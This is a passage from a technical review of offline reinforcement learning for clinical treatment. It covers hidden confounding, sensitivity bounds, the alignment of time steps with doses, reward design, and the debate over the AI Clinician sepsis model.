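The data cannot confirm this because they show each patient's outcome under only one course of treatment. The bottom row of the table fits two explanations equally well. Either doctors gave a helpful drug to sicker patients, or they gave it at random and it kills patients. Even data from a million more patients would not rule out either explanation.

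Researchers sometimes treat the problem as settled once they have assumed a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) shows why that isn't enough, with a Markov decision process whose state has a recorded part $s$ and a hidden part $u$. Doctors act on both parts. The log then gives

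$$P_{\text{log}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s,u,a)\,P(u \mid s,a)$$

whereas a policy that uses only $s$ needs the same sum with $P(u \mid s)$ as the weights. In the example, 80% of treated patients looked ill, compared with 50% of all patients. The process is Markov in the full state, but the recorded part still gives the wrong answer.

Testing the recorded states for the Markov property would not reveal the error either. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) construct a random walk in which the hidden factor is redrawn at random at each step. The recorded states pass any such test, and the behaviour policy appears to choose between two actions with equal probability, yet the transition probabilities estimated from the log are wrong.

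### How strong would the hidden reason have to be?

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounder with a limit on its strength. Kallus and Zhou limit how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of an action away from the odds the log shows:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

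At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for patients who looked ill, 1 to 4 for those who looked well and 1 to 1 overall, so $\Gamma$ is 4. A researcher who doesn't know $\Gamma$ can try several values. Each value implies that the correct importance weight of a treated patient lies between $1 + 1/\Gamma$ and $1 + \Gamma$, and the weights must add up to 1,000. Giving the large weights to patients who died produces the lowest possible survival rate, and giving them to survivors produces the highest.

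| Limit $\Gamma$ | Survival if doctors treat everyone | Survival if doctors treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 58.8% to 72.5% | 77.5% to 85% |
| 2 | 50.5% to 75.3% | 73% to 86.5% |
| 4 | 41.9% to 79.4% | 55% to 88.8% |

The ranges first touch when $\Gamma$ is about 1.83. The conclusion against the drug therefore holds only if bedside impressions shift the odds of treatment by a factor of less than 1.83, which few clinicians would believe. At the correct limit of 4, the analysis no longer supports this false conclusion. Both ranges contain the true values, but they overlap too much to show which policy is better.

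Kallus and Zhou extend the idea to infinite sequences of decisions and prove that their bounds are as tight as the data and the limit allow. The hidden factor may be a lasting trait, such as a patient's attitude to risk, or a new influence at each step, but earlier treatment must not change it. Without that restriction, they warn, the bounds may need to be "exponentially conservative". They tested the method on a two-state random walk and a grid of nine squares, both much smaller than a hospital record.

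Namkoong and colleagues show how quickly the problem grows with the number of decisions. In their example, a hidden coin flip alone determines the outcome, and the actions have no effect. The actions could represent giving or withholding a useless drug when half of all patients will survive regardless. At each step, patients who will survive have a 59% chance of receiving the drug, and the others have a 41% chance. After one decision, 59% of treated patients survive. After ten, 97% of patients who always received the drug survive, compared with 3% of those who never did. The drug would appear highly effective even with unlimited data.

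The bounds widen just as fast, because the uncertainty about each decision's weight multiplies over the trajectory. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden factors can affect every decision. They then study cases where hidden factors affect only one decision. An example is the choice of the first antibiotic for a patient arriving with sepsis, after which the team follows a protocol based on recorded measurements.

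For that case they derive a bound from a regression that counts outcomes worse than predicted $\Gamma$ times as heavily as better ones, which pulls the estimate towards the worst case. They tested it on a sepsis simulator in which giving antibiotics at once was better and the hidden confounding had a strength of 5. (Their $\Gamma$ compares patients who have different hidden factors, so it is larger than Kallus and Zhou's for the same situation.) Under the new bounds, immediate antibiotics still came out better up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 under a simpler bound that multiplies or divides every weighted outcome by $\Gamma$. Beyond about ten steps, poor overlap made estimation difficult even in the simulator.

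The right $\Gamma$ cannot be determined from logged data, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. Kallus and Zhou recommend using the results to decide whether to investigate further, collect more data or run a trial, not to replace a trial.

### Instruments, proxies and imagined trials

An *instrumental variable* affects the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose two hospitals admit similar patients, but out of habit one gives the drug to 60% of them and the other to 40%. If 74.5% survive at the first and 73% at the second, 20 extra treatments per 100 patients lead to 1.5 extra survivors, or 7.5 per 100 extra treatments. This matches the drug's true average effect in the example, and the researcher can calculate it without knowing which patients looked ill.

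Habits that come without other differences are hard to find. Rhee, whose stroke study appears below, tried each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument among 6,458 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but in 10 of 28 checks, patients at high-rate and low-rate hospitals differed in other ways. Rhee therefore did not interpret the estimate as causal.

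*Proxy variables* are recorded traces of the hidden factor. Suppose a nurse rated each patient as well or ill and was right 90% of the time. A researcher could score treated patients 99.4 if the nurse rated them well and 55.6 if ill. Those scores average 95 among patients who truly looked well and 60 among those who truly looked ill, which are the correct survival rates with treatment. Applying the same scores to all 1,000 patients gives the correct average of 77.5. Statisticians call such a scoring rule a *bridge function*. The researcher doesn't know how often the nurse was right, so finding the rule requires a second, independent proxy. Kallus and Zhou observe that methods of this kind in effect require a proxy for every hidden confounder.

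In *target trial emulation*, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatment strategies it would compare, when follow-up would start and what outcome would count. They then follow that protocol as closely as the records allow. This prevents design mistakes, such as misaligning treatments and measurements in time, and makes clear which confounders the analysis has to measure, but it can't supply confounders that nobody recorded. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2022), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, list offline learning studies of sepsis treatment and of taking patients off ventilators, and report that none of them used this framework.

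### Checking balance in the sepsis records

Spear and colleagues asked whether sepsis studies would pass a check that is routine in causal inference. After weighting patients by the inverse of their probability of treatment, the treated and untreated groups should have the same average for every recorded feature:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=1\}\,S}{\hat{e}(S)} - \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=0\}\,S}{1-\hat{e}(S)}\right] = 0$$

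Here $\hat{e}(S)$ is the estimated probability of treatment. In the earlier log where doctors treated nearly all severe patients, 87% of treated patients and 0.4% of untreated patients were severe. After weighting, both figures are 40%. If the estimated probabilities were wrong, the two figures would still differ.

For a sequence of decisions, the check compares patients who received different sequences of doses, weighting each patient by the product of the probabilities so far. Spear and colleagues divided each difference by its standard error and used a common threshold of 0.25. They used the same data and definitions as a well-known series of sepsis studies that began with the AI Clinician, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. The later studies they examined had not modelled the doctors' choices, so they built such a model themselves.

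The typical difference exceeded the threshold. On held-out patients, weighting made the groups more alike only for the first two steps, or eight hours. With fluids as the only treatment, which leaves five possible actions, it did so for four steps. Cutting the stays short sometimes extended this to three steps with all 25 actions and to five with fluids alone. The groups soon become tiny because four steps with 25 actions allow 390,625 sequences of doses, and some weights grew so large that their variance exceeded what the computer could represent.

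Spear and colleagues show that two standard remedies for large weights, clipping and dividing by the sum of the weights, only appeared to restore balance. Once every patient's weight reaches the cap, all weights are equal and cancel out, so the balance check compares the unweighted groups. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect when few patients share a sequence.

They conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias, from a hidden confounder or a wrong model of the doctors' choices, or the check is too noisy to judge such long sequences. Either way, nobody has shown that the studies are statistically robust.

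The check is more a test of the model than of hidden confounding. If the probabilities are correct given the recorded features, those features will balance no matter what the record omits. The example at the start of this section has no recorded features to compare, so the check can't detect that the drug's estimated effect has the wrong sign. Failing the check also doesn't prove that the published values are wrong, especially those from fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't use the doctors' probabilities.

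### A gain that disappeared in the stroke registry

Rhee's study shows how the definition of the reward can make a patient's condition at admission look like a benefit of treatment. The study used data from 44,894 patients at 20 large Korean hospitals. At each of two decision points, the policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. The main outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee trained policies with conservative Q-learning and estimated their value with fitted Q-evaluation.

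The standard reward combined the negative of the disability score divided by 6, a penalty for death, a bonus for a near-complete recovery and a small term for early changes in stroke severity. With this reward, the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0069. When Rhee added a penalty of 0.2 for marked deterioration within 72 hours, the apparent gain rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002.

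Next, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from 743 features known before treatment, and based the reward only on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. A patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3 now yields a higher reward than one predicted to score 1 who ends at 2. Subtracting the predicted risk of deterioration can adjust the deterioration penalty in the same way.

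| Apparent gain over the doctors | Raw outcome | Outcome minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No deterioration penalty | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Raw penalty | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Penalty minus predicted risk | not reported | +0.0025 |

With both adjustments, the gain was 0.0025, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.29). Adjusting only the outcome turned the largest gain into a loss. All the figures are small. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so even a gain of 0.0101 is only 6% of a point.

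A prediction made from admission data does not depend on the treatment that follows. Subtracting it from the disability score raises the value of the learned policy and the doctors' policy by the same amount, so an exact estimate of the gain between two given policies would not change. Retraining on the new reward may change the policy, but a gain that depends on something no treatment can affect is poor evidence of better treatment. Part of the gain may have come from ordinary confounding, because the prediction used 743 features and the policy's state used only 421.

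The three-month comparison has a flaw because the adjusted reward also dropped the death penalty and the recovery bonus. A second comparison, of disability after one year in 35,744 patients, avoids this because the two rewards differ only in whether they subtract the average or the predicted score. The gain in this comparison fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004, which is stronger evidence for Rhee's interpretation than the three-month result.

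Rhee had also calculated an *E-value*, a common measure of robustness to hidden confounding. It is the risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The E-value is 3.4 for an observed risk ratio of 2, and it was 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101. The higher value is less reassuring than it looks, because the E-value covers only factors missing from the data, and severity was in the data. Severity affected the result through the reward, which the formula doesn't account for.

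The calculation behind the 18.37 figure is also weak. Rhee had no risk ratio, and instead divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential, a conversion the paper describes as non-standard. A more precise estimate of the same tiny gain therefore gets a higher E-value. The E-value is 18 if 3 evaluation runs count as independent, 36 if 5 do, and 302 if all 15 do.

Other analyses also showed little remaining gain. In a comparison of patients with and without statins, which used no reinforcement learning, the same adjustment removed 75% of the apparent benefit. None of the drug comparisons showed a significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes.

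The adjustment is imperfect because an approximate comparison may lose some of a drug's benefit when doctors nearly always give the drug to one kind of patient, whose predicted outcome then already includes that benefit. Rhee puts the loss at up to 27%. Correcting for it would raise the gain from 0.0033 to 0.0045, still less than 3% of a point. The study also uses only one registry, whose hospitals follow guidelines closely, and has a single author, who works for a medical AI company. Since 98.3% of the features barely changed between the two decisions, it provides little evidence about treatments that doctors adjust many times.

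### Outcomes missing because of their size

Rhee had to exclude about 4,900 patients with no recorded three-month outcome, and their strokes had been more severe on average. Whether an outcome is recorded often depends on the outcome itself. Suppose half the patients on a treatment have a quality-of-life score of 80 and half a score of 40, but 90% of the first group return the questionnaire and only 30% of the second. The returned scores average 70, while the average for all patients is 60, so a policy whose patients drop out when they feel worse will look better than it is.

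In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) recover the missing rewards from the next recorded state. For example, patients who skip a questionnaire may still have a blood test at their next visit. Suppose the test is normal for 80% of patients with a questionnaire score of 80 and for 20% of those with a score of 40. A bridge function that assigns 93.3 to a normal test and 26.7 to an abnormal one averages 80 in the first group and 40 in the second. Its average over all patients is the correct 60.

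The researcher can learn this function from patients who returned the questionnaire, provided that, among patients with the same state, treatment and score, the next state is unrelated to whether the score is missing. The next state must also distinguish between all possible rewards, so a blood test with two results is not enough if quality of life has five levels. Wei and colleagues fill in the missing rewards and then apply a form of fitted Q-evaluation. They report better results than existing methods on simulated data and sepsis records. Their method assumes that doctors acted only on the recorded state, so it does not correct for reasons missing from the record.

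### Carrying a policy to other patients

Hidden reasons also make it harder to use a policy in a new place. In the example, the drug saves 5 in every 100 patients who look well and 10 in every 100 who look ill, an average of 7.5. At a hospital where 80% of patients look ill, it would save 9 in every 100. A researcher could work this out by estimating the drug's effect in each group and reweighting the two effects to match the new hospital, but only if the records showed who looked ill.

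Liao and colleagues combine several data sets, each of which may supply something the others lack, such as an instrument or a proxy for the hidden factor. The researcher first draws a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ between each source and the new population. The researcher then applies rules for such diagrams to determine whether the data are enough to calculate an action's effect in the new population. If they are, the method estimates bridge functions and chooses the policy with the highest cautious estimate of value.

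For single decisions and simple models, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks with the square root of the number of records. For sequences, the method also assumes that random variation in the next state follows a normal distribution. Liao and colleagues support the method with numerical experiments. The guarantees hold only if the diagram is right, and nobody can tell from a log that an arrow between a hidden reason and the outcome is missing.

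## How do choices about time steps, states and rewards change the learned policy?

A raw hospital record is a list of events with times, such as a blood pressure reading at 08:15 and a drug started at 08:30. Most learning algorithms need rows of state, action, reward and next state at regular time steps, so researchers must first convert the record. This conversion can hide a doctor's reasons for a treatment even when the hospital recorded them. Two teams that convert the same record differently can end up with policies that recommend different treatments.

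### From a raw record to rows of data

The table shows twelve hours of an invented intensive care record, divided into the four-hour windows that most sepsis studies use.

| | 04:00–08:00 | 08:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure readings | 62, 56 | 52 at 08:15, 70 at 10:00, 79 at 11:30 | 78, 80 |
| Average | 59 | 67 | 79 |
| Vasopressor | None | High dose from 08:30 | Low dose |

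Averaging the readings in a window hides the most alarming one, 52, because the average is an unremarkable 67. Doses lose detail too. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, define the action as the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a window. A litre of fluid given in fifteen minutes is therefore the same action as a litre spread over four hours, and ten minutes at a high vasopressor dose is the same as four hours at that dose. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out another error: if a treatment is missing from the record, the window gets too low a dose level, which shifts the estimated value of each action.

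### Pairing a dose with its own consequences

Next, the researcher has to pair the summaries with the doses. A window's average is complete only when the window ends, so pairing entries from the same column can match a dose with readings it has affected. This would pair 59 with no drug, 67 with a high dose and 79 with a low dose, but two of the three readings behind the 67 came after the drug was started and were probably higher because of it.

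A policy that copies these pairs gives no drug at 08:00, when the latest complete average is 59 and the patient's blood pressure is falling. At noon, when the average is 67, it gives a high dose, although the doctors had moved to a low one. The correct pairs match each average with the dose in the next window, so 59 goes with the high dose and 67 with the low dose.

Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo analysed this mistake in *Off by a beat* (2026), published in npj Digital Medicine. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the sepsis papers the team examined contained it, including the team's own earlier work. Policies learned from misaligned data would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, these policies did not change mortality, whereas policies learned from correctly aligned data reduced it by 8–10%. It is unclear from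 the university's account whether this decrease is relative or in percentage points. If 21% of patients die, as in the records Gottesman and colleagues used, a relative decrease of that size would save about 2 patients in every 100.

The correction is to shift the action index back by one step. Sun and Tang, who use the corrected form, define the measurements $o_k$ and the treatment $a_k$ by the windows they come from:

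$$o_k \text{ from } [t_k,\, t_{k+1}), \qquad a_k \text{ from } [t_{k+1},\, t_{k+2})$$

The mistake doesn't show up in test data prepared in the same way. Importance sampling favours a policy when its dose matches the logged dose in the same row. In misaligned test data, an average of 67 again appears beside a high dose, so the policy seems to agree with the doctors. Fitted Q-evaluation also overestimates the effect of a high dose at 67, because patients who respond well to the drug have a higher average in that window and are more likely to survive. Doctors at the bedside have to choose the dose before they know the response.

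Sometimes the state contains the action. In *Position*, a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed a feature that recorded the fluid given over four hours because that fluid was part of the action. With that feature, a policy could match the doctors' fluid doses perfectly in misaligned test data, but at the bedside it would only repeat the dose from the previous four-hour window.

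The correction also creates a problem. In the example, the doctor started the drug at 08:30 because of the reading of 52 at 08:15. In the corrected data, the decision follows the 04:00–08:00 average and the 52 comes after the decision, so the low reading that prompted the drug looks like a result of the drug.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens, using the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a decrease or a stop. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. In over 70% of these pairs, the reading and the adjustment fell into the same window, so the corrected alignment reversed their order. This is hard to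 avoid with such short delays, because an adjustment made 14 minutes after a reading falls into the same one-hour window about 77% of the time, and into the same four-hour window about 94% of the time.

The reading that prompted the adjustment is in the raw record but missing from the prepared state, so it acts like an unrecorded confounder. Corrected data are still better than misaligned data, because the policy learns from information it will have when it chooses a dose.

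### A simulated trial of fixed time steps

Frost and colleagues then tested how fixed time steps affect the learned policy. They used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies of insulin-control algorithms. They used 18 of the 30 virtual patients for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A reinforcement learning agent trained in the simulator stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician. Each insulin rate it chose stayed in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

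The researchers prepared the agent's log in four ways. One version kept the original decision times, another treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and the other two averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning on each version, with 50 runs per combination, and then used the learned policies to treat the test patients.

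With the original decision times, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results were worse with ten-minute steps and continued to worsen with two-hour and then four-hour windows. Trained on four-hour windows, all three methods did worse than the simulated clinician and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original log. The averaged versions already used the corrected alignment, so that correction didn't prevent the loss. The original log also produced the best policies when the simulator allowed a new decision every ten minutes, so unpredictable timing during treatment can't fully explain the difference.

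The ten-minute version contains no averages, but it overstates how often the policy can change the dose. A rate that is safe for ten minutes may be dangerous if it continues for two hours. Frost and colleagues also suspect that mistakes accumulate when one two-hour infusion is split into twelve decisions.

Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original and ten-minute logs. On the averaged logs, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the simulated clinician for policies that did no better than the clinician. It had learned from the same averaged data as the policies. Averaging made sudden changes in insulin look gradual, so the glucose movements that followed them seemed to result from gradual changes. Applying the evaluation to the starting states of unseen patients did not reveal the error, because it had still learned what follows each dose from the averaged logs.

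The policies trained on the original log used a *semi-Markov* method, which records how long each decision lasted. If a decision lasts $\Delta t$ time steps, the learning target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the discounted sum of the rewards during that time. For a dose held for two hours, the method multiplies the value of the next state by $\gamma^{12}$ instead of $\gamma$. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already objected to the artificial reshaping of irregular data. Even so, 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used resampled data, and only one modelled irregular decision times.

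The size of the loss in real hospitals is unknown. The simulator's decision times were random, whereas doctors intervene sooner when a patient deteriorates. The simulated patients also had only a few measurements, which may make the results more sensitive to averaging than results from full hospital records would be.

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays. Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies they list used only four-hour steps. They tested each policy on data prepared at every step size, using rules that translate doses from one step size to another. Policies with one-hour or two-hour steps were the most stable and did best overall when the learning algorithm used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour, but the pattern changed when they modelled that behaviour differently.

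These estimates don't show that shorter steps would save lives. The clinicians' survival rate of 94.09% lies within the 95% confidence interval for 15 of the 16 selected policies that used the fixed estimate. Shorter steps also made evaluation harder because of the curse of horizon. The largest effective sample size among the candidate policies was about 80 on one-hour data and over 350 on eight-hour data. The discount factor was 0.99 per step at every step size, so survival 48 hours away counted for 62% of its value with one-hour steps and 94% with eight-hour steps. Discounting may therefore account for part of any difference between the policies.

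### Grouping patients and limiting treatments

A state also has to summarise the patient's history. Gottesman and colleagues say that predicting the response to a vasopressor may require the last dose, the total dose so far or every dose, depending on the clinical problem.

A 2018 study tested how much a simple summary of patients' current measurements affects a learned sepsis policy. The study used k-means, a standard algorithm that starts from random centres and gathers similar measurements around them, to sort the measurements into 100 groups. The policy gave one recommendation for each group. Repeating the process from four other random starts produced policies that agreed with the first on only 26% (±5 percentage points) of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14% (±2 points). Two policies that chose at random among the 25 dose combinations would agree 4% of the time.

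The small number of records for some doses in each group helps to explain this disagreement. The data contain roughly 250,000 four-hour steps, and 100 groups with 25 possible doses make 2,500 combinations, so each combination has about 100 steps on average, but unusual doses have far fewer. Moving a few patients from one group to another can change which dose looks best. The disagreement would be harmless if many doses were about equally good, but then there would be little reason to prefer the policy's dose to the doctor's. Grouping can also make a policy's value impossible to determine, as Lee and colleagues found for published data sets.

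Later studies, including Sun and Tang's, often use a recurrent neural network, which updates its summary of the patient with each new set of measurements. This avoids sorting patients into fixed groups, but network training also starts from random values, so researchers still need to check that repeated runs give similar recommendations.

Limiting the available treatments can also distort a policy. Gottesman and colleagues trained an agent that could decide only when to intubate patients (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, it no longer overused mechanical ventilation. A policy for a single drug may likewise recommend that drug to patients who need a different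 treatment.

### What the reward counts

Many sepsis studies reward only survival. Riachi and colleagues note that this reward is simple and hard to specify wrongly, but it gives so little feedback that learning needs more data and value estimates become noisier. According to *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design for intensive care, survival can also be a misleading signal for learning, because robust patients may survive poor treatment and very ill patients may die despite good treatment.

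Researchers therefore often add rewards for short-term improvements. One sepsis reward that Luo and colleagues tested uses the SOFA score $\kappa$, which measures organ failure from 0 to 24, and the blood level of lactate $v$, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Its main terms at each step are

$$r_t = -0.125\,(\kappa_{t+1}-\kappa_t) - 2\tanh(v_{t+1}-v_t)$$

There is also a small penalty when organ failure persists unchanged, and a final reward of +15 for survival or −15 for death.

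The function $\tanh$ limits the effect of large changes, so a patient whose lactate spikes and slowly recovers can receive a higher total reward than one whose lactate never changes. If lactate rises by 4 units in one step, the reward falls by 2.0 points. If lactate then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four steps, each step adds about 1.5 points, or 6.1 in total. The net gain is about 4.1 points before discounting, compared with zero for stable lactate. The organ-failure term has no such limit, so an equal rise and fall cancel out.

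Smaller intermediate rewards reduce the damage a loophole can do. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* limited its organ-failure term to 0.10 per step and its glucose term to 0.05, compared with a final reward of +1 for survival or −1 for death.

Short-term comfort can also conflict with survival. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies for painkillers and sedatives on data from 47,144 intensive care stays. One minimised only reported pain, while the other also minimised deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with a death penalised ten times as heavily as maximum pain throughout the stay. On held-out stays, patients died slightly more often when their treatment was closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.12) and less often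 when it was closer to the joint policy (−0.32). The two policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses.

These correlations show that the choice of reward changed which patients' treatment the policy resembled, but not that following the joint policy would save lives. Very ill patients may receive unusual doses and die more often for other reasons, which would make any policy close to ordinary dosing look safer.

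*medR* proposes rewarding physiological stability during training, then using mortality to judge whether that reward produced a good policy. In its experiments, training on mortality alone gave the lowest return in both the sepsis and ventilation tasks. Adjusting for prognosis matters here, as it did in the Korean stroke registry.

### Checks on data preparation and rewards

Researchers can detect misalignment by using the times in the raw record to check that, in every row, the latest measurement in the state comes before the treatment starts. They can also replay test patients' raw records in order, giving the policy only what doctors had recorded by each decision time. This catches look-ahead errors that would go unnoticed in a test set prepared the same way as the training data, but it cannot show how patients would have responded to other doses.

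Researchers can measure how much a policy depends on random starts, patient groupings and time-step sizes by repeating the whole process with different ones and reporting how often the recommended treatment changes. Sun and Tang's method of testing each policy at several time-step sizes helps show whether a policy scores higher because it is better or because its test was easier.

Comparing rewards requires keeping the rest of the training setup the same, so that any differences between the policies come from the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) did this by training policies under several rewards with the same algorithm, network and settings. The policies also need to be compared on a common outcome, such as survival, because a score of 10 under one reward may mean something quite different under another.

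Luo and colleagues also recommend comparing learned policies with naive ones, such as choosing doses at random, never giving a drug or always giving the maximum dose. In their 17,550 evaluations on sepsis data, results varied with the reward and the evaluation method, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. If random dosing appears to outperform doctors, researchers should question the evaluation before trusting its results for any learned policy.

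## What has been shown in medicine, from sepsis records to tests with patients?

Much of the medical work on offline reinforcement learning goes back to the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. Its developers presented it in *Nature Medicine* in November 2018 and made their code public. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that well over a dozen preprints had used their sepsis data by March 2019. The system also drew detailed criticism. Later studies have used more hospitals and more cautious policies, but most of their evidence still comes from records.

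### The AI Clinician's data and claims

The developers learned the policy from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They tested it on 3,417 patients held back from that database and on 80,257 patients from eRI, which covers many American hospitals. The MIMIC-III data run from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided this period into four-hour steps and sorted patients' measurements into 750 groups, which served as the states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels that Gottesman and colleagues also used. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

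For each state and dose, the developers counted which states patients moved to next. They calculated the policy with the highest expected reward, leaving out doses that doctors had rarely given in each state. The resulting policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and vasopressors for more patients, mostly at low doses.

Using weighted importance sampling, the developers estimated that this policy had a higher value than the doctors' own treatment. They also reported that, in the eRI data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. No doctor in the study treated a patient on the system's advice.

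### The criticism and the reply

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues challenged these claims in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, and Komorowski and colleagues replied point by point.

Jeter and colleagues wanted more evidence that the table of transition probabilities fitted the data. In reply, the developers simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average simulated stay lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

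This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can't tell a dying patient from a recovering one could achieve it too. Suppose 1,000 patients spend 14,420 steps in intensive care, and 225 of them die. A model that puts every patient in the same state would give each of them a 225 in 14,420 chance of dying at each step and a 775 in 14,420 chance of being discharged alive. In simulations, 22.5% of patients would die and the average stay would last 14.42 steps, matching the real figures. The developers' simulation also followed the doctors' policy, so it didn't test the doses that the AI Clinician would choose but doctors usually wouldn't.

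A second criticism concerned how the developers had estimated the policy's value. When Jeter and colleagues estimated the value of never giving either drug, that policy beat the doctors' treatment in most repetitions. The developers replied that weighted importance sampling evaluates such a policy using only patients who received neither drug, and those are the healthiest patients. If the AI Clinician benefited from the same bias, they argued, it would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

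The reply explains the absurd result but also acknowledges that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' decisions. The weights can't correct for how sick patients were when few records match the policy or when the 750 states leave out why doctors chose a treatment. Both problems can also affect the estimate for a policy that gives more drugs than doctors do.

The developers also pointed out that the recommended doses were not very unusual. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time. But, as with other sepsis policies, few patients would have received the recommended dose at every step of a stay.

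The claim about mortality and matching doses has a separate weakness. The original graph plotted mortality against the average difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, so a patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The developers acknowledged this and offered a new graph that added up the differences regardless of direction. That total tends to be larger for patients who need more drugs for longer, so it still partly measures how ill they were.

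Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, showed that such graphs can be misleading. They drew the graphs for a policy learned from sepsis records, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave treatment. All three graphs had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality where the dose given matched the dose recommended. For vasopressors, the three were indistinguishable.

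The shape comes largely from how the researchers grouped the doses. Most vasopressor doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every group except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the graph. So for most patients, the difference between the actual and the recommended dose is roughly the actual dose. Since doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, mortality rises with the difference whatever the policy recommends.

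The table lists other points from the exchange.

| Criticism by Jeter and colleagues | Reply by the developers |
|---|---|
| The reward ignores blood pressure, which guidelines say to keep at 65 mmHg or above | Trials of different blood pressure targets found no difference in mortality, and improving short-term measures can reduce long-term survival |
| Four-hour steps are too long for drugs that need rapid adjustment | The steps are coarse, but they were a compromise with the available data, and later versions may shorten them |
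| The recommendations for one patient with low blood pressure look wrong | They came from the critics' own model, and the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for over ten hours, probably for reasons outside the record |
| An attempted replication on 5,366 patients raised doubts about the results | All those patients had received both drugs, so the data could not show when to start treatment |
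| An implausible 83.5% of the eRI patients appear to have had sepsis | The figure is about 10.4% after including 901,383 patients who had no antibiotics or no samples tested for infection |
| Nearly two-thirds of patients received no vasopressor, so they didn't need the system | Doctors' decisions are not a gold standard, and more patients might benefit from a low dose |

The replies about the replication and the sepsis rate are convincing. The explanation of the patient with low blood pressure helps the developers less, because if doctors had unrecorded reasons for this patient's treatment, they may have had such reasons with other patients too. The developers accepted that the system might have learned some incorrect decisions. They called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses, and said it needed prospective testing. The exchange took place before researchers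 found that most sepsis studies had misaligned doses and measurements.

### How the choice of estimator changes the winner

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether the usual estimators could distinguish good sepsis treatment policies from bad ones. They randomly split their 19,275 patients into training and test groups 50 times, learned a policy from each training group, and estimated its value with a learned model of patients and with four forms of importance sampling.

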